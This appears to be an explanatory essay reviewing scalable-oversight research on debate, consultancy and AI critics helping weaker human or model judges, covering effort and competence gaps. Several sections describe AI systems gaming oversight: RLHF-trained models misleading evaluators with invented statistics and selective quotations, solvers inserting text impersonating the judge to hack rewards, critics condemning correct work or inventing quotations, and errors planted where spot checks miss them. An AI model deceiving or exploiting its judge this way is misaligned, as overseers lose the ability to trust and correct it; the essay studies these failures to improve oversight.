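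A long enough debate would also close the effort gap. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the two debaters together could quote 500 characters per round from a story of about 27,700, so 56 rounds would have been enough to reveal all of it. The penalty for requesting more rounds was partly meant to prevent this. A judge who starts at even odds can gain at most one point from the debate, so with a penalty of 0.05 points per round, it never makes sense to plan on more than 20 extra rounds. By then the judge would have seen less than two fifths of the story. A competence gap would remain without such a penalty, because the novice could read the whole algebra book and still not know which line applied.

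Competence also does not make up for missing information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a leading model that checked answers without seeing their source did worse than a mid-tier model that could see it. A method that closes a competence gap may therefore do nothing to close an information gap, and vice versa.

Debates about fiction also don't test the effect of the judge's prior opinions. People who supervise AI on medical or political questions will often have a view before the debate begins. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with judges who held mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Their accuracy rose from about 63% before a debate to 70% after it. Debate also did better than consultancy, so the advantage of having an opponent doesn't seem to depend on the judge having no prior opinion.

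### Sources too long to read

Hiding the story from the judge better imitates a different problem, in which the material is available but nobody has time to read it all. For example, an overseer may have to judge a claim about everything an AI agent did in a week, a program with millions of lines, or all the published research on a drug. Much of this material may be easy to understand, but the AI chooses which parts to show, and it can mislead the overseer even if every quotation is genuine. Dishonest consultants did this in both experiments by quoting lines that seemed to support their answer and leaving out lines that refuted it.

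Michael and colleagues argue that their design resembles a debate on a hard scientific question, because the debaters drew on a source far too long to fit in the debate. Judges reached good verdicts after seeing very little of that source, which the researchers consider promising for bodies of knowledge that no judge could become familiar with.

In this defence, the hidden story represents an extreme effort gap. An overseer with one hour and a million pages can read so few of them that their position is nearly the same as having none. Establishing the correct answers would be difficult with a real source of that length, whereas several people can read a 5,000-word story and agree on the answers. The defence also fits the null results, because ninety seconds of skimming can compete with a debater on a short story but not on a million pages.

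Real overseers would have one advantage over the judges in these experiments, because they could open the source and read the lines around a suspicious quotation. But Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold when the debaters have to draw on much more evidence. Poor choice of quotations was already the main problem with stories of about 7,000 tokens, so an honest debater may also fail to find the decisive line among a million pages.

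What a story describes is also true within that story, so if it describes a ship returning to the Moon, the ship did return. Most sources lack this authority, since a published study can be wrong and an agent's record of its own actions can be incomplete. A verified quotation from such a source proves only that the words are there, so debaters would also have to argue about whether to believe the source. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data for physics. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters should be able to run the program in debates about software, and that in debates about unsettled scientific questions they might even propose experiments for the judge to carry out.

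## Tests where reading longer does not help the judge

A test of a competence gap needs questions that the judge gets wrong even with all the material and plenty of time. To show that questions meet this requirement, an experimenter has to give people everything they might need and a long time to work, and find that most still fail.

### GPQA and its web-using non-experts

David Rein and colleagues did roughly this in 2023 when they built GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. They hired people who held or were studying for PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry to write multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field then answered the questions, as did people with similar training in a different field, so a chemist might get a question about quantum mechanics. These non-experts could use the web freely, apart from AI assistants. Specialists scored 65% and non-experts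 scored 34%. The specialists' score rises to 74% if errors they later recognised as clear mistakes are discounted.

For the non-experts, this is close to a pure competence gap. The web supplied most of the material they could have wanted, yet after half an hour with it they scored only nine points above guessing. Still, 34% is only one point on the curve a(t). Nobody measured what the chemist would score after a week with a physics textbook, although much of that week would count as training rather than time spent on the question. The gap also depends on how much accuracy the job requires, and if it requires 90%, the specialists have a gap too.

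Models have since overtaken the specialists. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1 had outscored experts with PhDs on GPQA's hardest questions. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues listed graduate-level science among the things that leading models, including some with downloadable weights, do well. Researchers running a sandwiching experiment with a leading model can therefore no longer use specialists as the experts, but they can still use the answer key in their place.

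This arguably makes GPQA a better testbed for debate than it used to be. When Khan and colleagues tried it, their debaters did not know enough to make a persuasive case for the right answer. Today's debaters would know enough, and a non-expert judging them would be in much the same position that oversight researchers worry about. Most experimenters have instead used weaker models as judges, because models are cheaper and faster than people.

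### The same debates with and without a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compares judges who lack information with judges who lack ability. In this Google DeepMind study, copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three weaker models and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself judged the debates, and each judge also answered the questions alone.

In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, while in the other six the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six were exam questions from MMLU and GPQA, school mathematics, logic puzzles, questions that invite a popular misconception, and college-level questions with pictures.

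GPQA appears in both groups. In one version, everyone had only the question. In the other, the debaters could also quote from an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which made the task much simpler. The second version adds an information gap to the competence gap, and the debaters can then pass on most of what the judge lacks.

The table shows how each judge did after a debate, compared with answering alone. It leaves out the questions with pictures, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. Debate made no significant difference on those questions.

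| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, the middle two judges in capability, matter most. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so it had no competence gap. Debate clearly helped the middle two when the debaters could give them information from an article they couldn't see, and helped little or not at all otherwise. Even on the hidden-article tasks, every judge did better when given the article than when watching a debate about it.

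Debate did beat consultancy in both groups. But, as the paper acknowledges, consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge seem to present a competence gap, at least for these judges. For a model, the nearest equivalents of extra time are a longer debate and more reasoning before the verdict, and neither helped. Judges did about as well after one round as after three. Asking them to reason step by step lowered their accuracy or left it about the same, perhaps because they paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

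Many of the same questions would present at most an effort gap for a person. In the logic puzzles, the judge gets a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat" and must decide which of two chains of reasoning is valid. The invalid chain is a copy of the valid one with some statements negated, so anyone patient enough could find the difference.

The puzzles also test the theory of debate's assumption that the judge can evaluate single steps correctly. The researchers read 12 debates about the puzzles that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw. In those cases, the debate had directed the judge to the step that mattered, as intended, but it didn't help because the judge got that step wrong.

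A second version of the experiment let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people would use an adviser. On the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges who heard only this AI accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges were much better at catching wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Because most choices were right, the two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge. For training, though, catching wrong choices matters more, because approving them teaches the model to repeat them.

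The paper suggests that its results may understate what debate can do, because developers train models mainly to answer questions and seldom to judge an argument between two other models. A model with some practice at judging might benefit more from debate.

### Judges who check what the critic says

Elasky and colleagues asked when an opponent helps a judge who can already see everything. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy, free to take either side, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

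The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The table below gives gains in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked something out for itself, first without a critic and then with one.

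| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from a critic | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

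Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism rather than check it. The experiment cannot show how much each condition matters, because it had only five pairings and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

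Where a critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. For example, it might name an input on which the program fails. Finding such an input takes skill, but tracing what the program does with it is much easier. This is what we would expect from the argument that competence gaps can be reduced to effort gaps, and the critic helped judges that were far weaker than the models they judged. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and exchanging rebuttals added little.

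It is less clear whether these judges had a competence gap in the strict sense. They had all the material, but nobody tested how they would do with much longer to think or with a computer to run the programs. The puzzles don't create such a gap for people, since testing for ARC-AGI-2 confirmed that people could solve every one.

A judge can also reach good verdicts without checking anything. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* used 620 very hard questions from GPQA and two similar collections, on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, scored about 20% on their own, so the competence gap is as wide here as in any of these experiments.

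After a debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time. Tossing a coin to choose between the two models' answers would be right 50% of the time, so the arguments seem not to have helped these judges on average. In the paper's alternative, the two models look for the point on which they disagree and try to settle it between themselves. This raised the judges' accuracy to 62.1%.

The judges contributed very little to the 62.1% figure. When the two models reached agreement, GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the figure measures how often the models converged on the truth. The better model of each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so a judge who knew which model that was would have scored slightly higher by always believing it. The paper also assumes that both models are reasonably honest. If they were not, a judge who adopts whatever they agree on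 would have no protection.

*FindTheFlaws* provides datasets that can be used to tell whether a judge is checking an argument or deferring to it. They include 382 vetted solutions to GPQA's hardest questions, some correct and some with errors that experts wrote into them. The judge must decide whether each solution is flawed and, if so, locate the first error. Another part of the collection contains arguments with the correct conclusion that a computer program is wrong, but an incorrect explanation of why. A judge who accepts one of these arguments reaches the right verdict through reasoning that will fail on other programs.

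### People who know that the model is usually right

People defer too. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which participants knew that a model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four.

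Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after chatting with the model. The model scored 75% by itself, so anyone who had copied its answers would have beaten the average participant.

Half of the participants first read the model's best argument for each answer. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. The researchers had not planned the analysis behind the second of these findings.

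Participants gave the right answer in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. In 20, the model had simply supported the correct answer this time. Catching contradictions takes skill, but it doesn't help when the model's answers are consistent.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it on the web. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as those with it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%.

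Another ten people did the same research without seeing any answer from GPT-4, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had the model's help. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers held anyone back, but these scores do indicate that, for a good researcher, many of the questions presented an information gap that the web could close. For example, one question involved choosing the better of two Lojban translations that differed in a single word, which a dictionary could explain. Only some participants were left with a competence gap.

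After spending extra time on research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same thing happened among those offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of the model's answer made people trust its conclusion. The definition of an effort gap assumes that more time moves a judge towards the truth, but on questions where the model was wrong, which matter most for oversight, it moved the average participant further from the truth.

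The same researchers reanalysed the MMLU conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with an assistant had outscored both the assistant and people working alone. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right than those who asked once or not at all. This may be partly because harder questions prompted longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the model when you don't, which requires no ability to judge the model's reasoning. That strategy beats the model as long as people know things the model does not, and it will stop working as models come to know more. It does not explain the improvement on long stories, where few participants could have known the answer beforehand.

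### Laypeople and unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues got a more encouraging result with human participants. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false statement paired with it was that the country funded exploratory research into such flights and then gave up on them. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

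Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy condition, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%), but participants became more confident.

The improvement is real but modest. People in the debate condition started below the 50% that guessing would give and finished not far above it. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people in debate, and 41 and then 39 from 80 people in consultancy. On final scores alone, debate leads by about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The case for debate therefore rests on how much people's answers improved, and part of that improvement may come from an unluckily low start.

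Among people who had read a debate on the statements they were judging, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when small groups voted and confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

By the definitions used here, the experiment mostly tests an information gap. The participants could understand either statement about supersonic flights, and a short article on Concorde would have told most of them which was true. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard because the content is unfamiliar, not because they require long reasoning. They also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge doesn't know. Unlike judges in the hidden-story experiments, these participants had no verified quotations to rely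 on. They had to choose between two confident accounts of the facts, and they chose correctly slightly more than half the time.

In this experiment, Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong side half the time. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public experiment in which people judging a modern leading model did better with an oversight method than with an adviser that argues for whatever it believes. The result from Carro and colleagues does not fill that gap, because their consultant argued for the side it was given.

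### Explaining the rules of an invented language

Teaching, like debate, is a way to help a judge who lacks skill. In 2026, researchers tested teaching on 48 invented languages, each built from rules found in real languages. A strong model studied a glossary and 100 phrases with their English translations, then wrote a short summary of the grammar. A much weaker model then received the summary and the glossary and worked on 40 new phrases.

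In one of the languages, the word order is object, subject, verb, and an animal's name takes the prefix *donu-* when it is the object. *Donumigine fibativeb mikikerap* means "frog holds bird". A reader with only the glossary would know that the sentence involves a frog, a bird and holding, but not which animal holds the other.

The weaker model translated the new phrases and, separately, checked translations. Half of the translations it checked used the right words but broke one rule of grammar, as "bird holds frog" would here. Guessing would score 50% on the checking task.

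The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with the best summary or the complete rulebook than with the glossary alone. Its highest score, 19%, came from seeing all 100 examples, which let it copy patterns without applying any rules. The failure to translate with the rulebook is a competence gap by the strict definition, because the model had every rule it needed.

Yet the same model could use the best summary to check translations, and it was right 64% of the time with the summary and 51% without it. A judge can therefore sometimes recognise a mistake in work that it could not have done itself, which is the goal of every oversight method. But the model was still wrong more than a third of the time. The 13-point gain is also weak evidence that teaching can make up for missing skill, because the glossary alone contains no grammar and the summary supplied that missing information.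 The remaining errors come from the competence gap.

A somewhat stronger model, Gemma-3-12B, provides better evidence. It checked translations more accurately with the summary than with all 100 examples, reaching at most 77%. The strong model had written the summary from those same examples, so the summary contained no information about the grammar that the examples lacked. It helped by putting the grammar into a form the weaker model could use. The summary was also more useful than the complete rulebook, and in the translation task the researchers traced this advantage to clearer wording rather than the omission of confusing rules. This is one of the few results in which help narrows only a competence gap.

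The languages suit this method unusually well because a few exact sentences can describe everything that matters about their grammar, but could not fully describe a doctor's sense that a patient looks unwell.

Models that did the task well also did not always explain it well. With the examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of the phrases correctly, compared with 99% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did, while Opus's best summary helped as much as all 100. In the language with the frog and the bird, Sonnet's summary put the verb in the wrong place.

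When the researchers scrambled the word order in half of the examples, Opus often declined to state a rule about word order, while Sonnet still stated one. A judge who saw only the summary could not have known that the rule was doubtful.

### Whether a weak model can stand in for a person

Most of these experiments use a weak model in place of a person. This is reasonable if methods that help one also help the other, and there is some evidence that they do. Weak models were better at noticing that an AI had chosen the wrong answer when they also heard from an opponent, and the people in Recchia and colleagues' first study were better at it when they had read arguments for both sides. However, the models also became worse at accepting right answers, while the people did not.

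Carro and colleagues tested the substitution more directly by giving people and models the same kind of debate. The table shows the share of correct choices before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Before | After | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
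| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

An experimenter who had used only one of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma-3-4B or GPT-5.2 would not have predicted the result for people. With either of the first two, they would have concluded that these debates do harm, and with GPT-5.2, that they help a little.

The starting scores explain part of the difference. Most of these models had probably seen the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and might be persuaded of something false. To make the models more like uninformed people, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if it had been given the true belief, but its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% if it had been given the false one. However,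 a model playing someone with a false belief is not in the same position as a person who doesn't know the answer. The model was instructed to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, and the researchers accept that some of the results may reflect how it balanced the two.

Weak models also fail at different tasks than people do. Gemini Pro 1.5 made mistakes on logic puzzles that a patient person could solve, while leading models answer science questions that a physicist from another subfield cannot. When a model judge fails because it cannot apply a simple rule, the result is weak evidence about a human judge who reasons well but doesn't know the concepts involved.

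Voting raised the accuracy of groups of people by almost 20 points, but it made no significant difference for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold a true or false belief. Increasing the panels to seven copies made no significant difference either. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When panel members discussed a debate, those in the minority often gave way to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

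The choice of weak model also affects the result. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly but made both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 worse. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their data and suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, too, debate did relatively better with the stronger judges. If this is right, an experimenter can make debate look helpful or harmful by choosing a different judge, and nobody knows which weak model is as far behind today's debaters as a person would be behind a superhuman AI.

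The objection has less force when the supervisor will be a model. Developers already use models to score other models' answers during training, and in that role GPT-3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash is not a stand-in for a human. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to use a critic this way first measure, on their own tasks, whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

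## Models that err and models that mislead

The third premise of the case against long-document tests is that the models in them are not trying to mislead anyone. As a claim about the models' aims, this is mostly right. Bowman and colleagues' assistant usually accepted corrections, and debaters who defended a wrong answer did so because an experimenter had assigned it. But a judge can face misleading outputs even when no model intends to mislead, because training can favour whichever errors the judge overlooks. An error in an AI's work can come from one of three sources:

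- **Chance errors** are ordinary mistakes. They fall wherever the model's knowledge or skill runs out, whoever the judge is.
- **Selected errors** are mistakes that training has made more common because judges miss them. The model earned rewards for outputs that contained them.
- **Planted errors** are deliberate. The model puts an error in a particular place because the error serves some aim and the model expects it to go unnoticed.

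Selected and planted errors both make a model adversarial, in the sense that its outputs were chosen to get past the judge. With selected errors, the training process selects for those outputs.

This can happen without any intent, even if the model has no information about the judge. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 50 with an obvious flaw and 50 with a subtle one. The judge rejects 80% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, and therefore approves 10 + 30 = 40 wrong answers. If developers train the model to imitate the approved answers, three quarters of its wrong answers will now have subtle flaws. At the same rejection rates, the judge will approve 25 × 0.2 + 75 × 0.6 = 50 of the next 100 wrong answers.

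A judge can be weak for reasons other than a lack of time. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* also lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons people introduce systematic errors into a training signal.

### What a spot check can catch

The source of the errors matters a lot when a judge can read only part of the work. Suppose an AI writes a 200-page report and the judge reads ten pages, or 5%, picked at random. If the report contains 40 errors scattered independently, the judge has an 87% chance of reading at least one, because the chance of missing all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. If the report contains a single error, the judge has only a 5% chance of reading it, and would need to read 174 pages to raise that chance to 87%.

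An author who can predict the judge's reading habits can further lower the chance that the judge sees an error. If judges usually read nine pages of the 100-page main text and one page of the 100-page appendix, an error placed in the appendix has a 1% chance of being on the page they read.

Judges also fail to notice some of the errors they read. The table shows how much this lowers the chance that a judge who checks ten pages finds at least one error.

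| Errors in the report | Chance of noticing an error on a page the judge reads | Chance that the check exposes an error |
|---|---|---|
| 40, by chance | 100% | 87% |
| 40, by chance | 50% | 64% |
| 40, selected | 10% | 18% |
| 1, planted, pages picked at random | 100% | 5% |
| 1, planted in the appendix | 100% | 1% |

The 18% is probably too high. It assumes that the judge has an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each error, but selected errors tend to resemble each other, because training reinforces whatever worked. A judge who misses one of them may miss all the others for the same reason.

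A brief random check is therefore a good way to find out whether an honest author was careless, but a poor way to find selected errors, which the judge needs help to recognise. If the author has planted an error, picking pages unpredictably removes the author's advantage but only brings the chance of finding the error back up to 5%. An overseer worried about a single planted error needs a way to examine the whole report. Obfuscated arguments pose a similar problem, since a random check will usually miss one fatal flaw among many sound steps.

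### Natural and planted flaws in summaries

One way to examine everything is to have a model read the work and point out flaws to the judge. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Labellers received a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,800 words and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting. They had to list every flaw they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from a model and could adopt or edit any of them.

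A model wrote some of the summaries. For the others, a person wrote both an honest version and a misleading version with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. The writer recorded each planted flaw, so the researchers had a reference answer for it.

Labellers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries without help and in 78% with the model's criticisms. They found the planted flaws in misleading summaries 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, with a margin of about five points on each figure. Labellers could criticise a model's summary for any flaw but had to find one particular flaw in a misleading summary, so the figures don't show that planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones.

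The assistance could have raised these numbers by leading people to accept bad criticisms. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries which criticisms were valid. The writers accepted 73% of those from unaided labellers and 71% of those from aided ones, so the model's help produced more criticisms of about the same quality.

Without assistance, the labellers missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws, even though they had the whole passage and no time limit. The instructions told them to read only as much as they needed, but also to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Because the passages were short and ordinary, it seems more likely that the labellers stopped looking too early than that the flaws required unusual skill to spot. An effort gap can persist even when judges have plenty of time if a misleading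 answer convinces them that they have finished the work.

The experiment is a limited test of whether a critic can catch errors that a model plants on purpose. The people who planted the flaws were trying to fool other people, and they had no chance to learn which flaws the critic would miss. A model could learn this through training. If the critic were a copy of the model that planted the flaw, it might also notice the flaw and not report it.

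A critic model's failure to report a flaw would be weak evidence that an answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to recognise a flawed answer with their ability to describe the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though people could find fewer flaws in those summaries.

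### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on selected errors in work that people judge. In their experiment, approval of a model's answers rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed. The limits of three and ten minutes applied to the people who evaluated the models before and after training. The rewards during training came from other sources:

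- In one version of the reading task, a reward model imitated people who had judged answers and arguments with no time limit.
- In the other version, the reward model imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests available. People in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, and this reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other.

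None of these rewards was designed to make the model mislead anyone, and developers routinely use similar ones. Yet in the first version of the reading task, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. They were choosing between two answers, so random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%.

The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model's training as before it. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both times. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

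Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and contradicted itself less often.

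Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. So flaws in the other rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, probably caused the misleading answers.

The reading task used QuALITY questions and gave evaluators the passage, so this happened inside an effort gap. More time would presumably have helped them, although nobody tested that. A long-document test can therefore include a model that training has pushed towards misleading its judge. The third premise is a fair criticism of experiments that leave this training out, but not of long-document tests in general.

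Wen and colleagues point out that developers might not notice the problem either. A developer who checks a few outputs has many of the same weaknesses as other human judges, and may conclude that the model has improved.

### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) examined whether a critic could stop training from selecting errors. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of a held-out set of mathematics problems by itself. The stronger model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

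In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. Neither kind of training used reference answers, so the researchers could compare the judge's votes with them afterwards to measure how often the judge was wrong.

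Under ordinary training, the solver began to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver found this weakness without being told to impersonate anyone, and could exploit it on almost every problem.

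With a critic, the judge's verdicts agreed with the reference answers for much longer. The solver's accuracy on the held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under ordinary training and 77.3% for a model trained directly on reference answers. Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between those two baselines.

The gain is only two percentage points, based on four debate runs, three ordinary runs and one run with reference answers. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

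After the peak, accuracy fell under ordinary training while the reward kept rising, but under debate accuracy stayed close to its best level. These later results matter more because developers who have no reference answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the solver write its work in short numbered steps, a format that resembles decomposition, lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format distracted the solver from the mathematics, but the result also suggests that short steps alone don't protect a judge from a model trained against it.

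Debate needed its own restriction, a word limit on critiques. In early trials without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long criticism. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, but they also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error in detail, even when that would help. The researchers think debate training will probably end with the players hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players.

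A judge weakened by having to answer in fewer than 50 words, without reasoning first, needed more debate. With this judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to that of the normal judge with a single critique.

The researchers also found that models started hacking sooner when trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular questions. If so, a model can learn to exploit its judge from a few examples and then do so on problems it has never seen.

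### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate training does not always keep the judge reliable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its result with a concurrent experiment in which critics learned to win with spurious criticism. That experiment also used mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as solver and critic and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. During training, the critic condemned both correct and incorrect solutions in increasingly harsh language, and the judge rejected more of the correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first, then denounce the solution in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

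Surprisingly, the solver still became more accurate. Training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions, and that difference can remain even if the judge rejects most solutions of both kinds. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Someone who used these verdicts to decide which solutions to trust would discard most of the right ones, but a solver would still receive four times as much reward, on average, for a right solution as for a wrong one. Debate might therefore be useful for training a model even if it fails as a way to check the model's answers.

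Strict word limits on the DeepMind critics may partly explain why the two experiments differed. Problem difficulty may also have mattered, since the DeepMind problems were harder for the model, while Qwen could already solve most of its problems. The DeepMind researchers think this is why the other team limited Qwen's reasoning to 768 tokens. Having the last word cannot fully explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main version.

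Even there, the critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it sometimes complained instead about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, though the researchers cannot explain in detail why the judge remained reliable.

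A judge with more exploitable weaknesses might not remain reliable. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, who show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. But a debater who knows of a blind spot that all three share can steer every debate towards it.

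Carro and colleagues found some evidence that diversity helps AI judges. When panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When the panels were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The diverse panels also had varied personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. The debaters had not trained against either kind of panel, so it is also unclear whether they would learn to exploit a weakness that different models share.

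### What assigned dishonesty can stand in for

Most oversight experiments create dishonesty by assigning a person or model a wrong answer to defend. This is a reasonable way to test whether a judge can resist a well-argued falsehood, especially if the advocate is skilled and wants to win, like the dishonest human consultants in the hidden-story debates. It also shows which tactics work, such as leaving out the decisive quotation.

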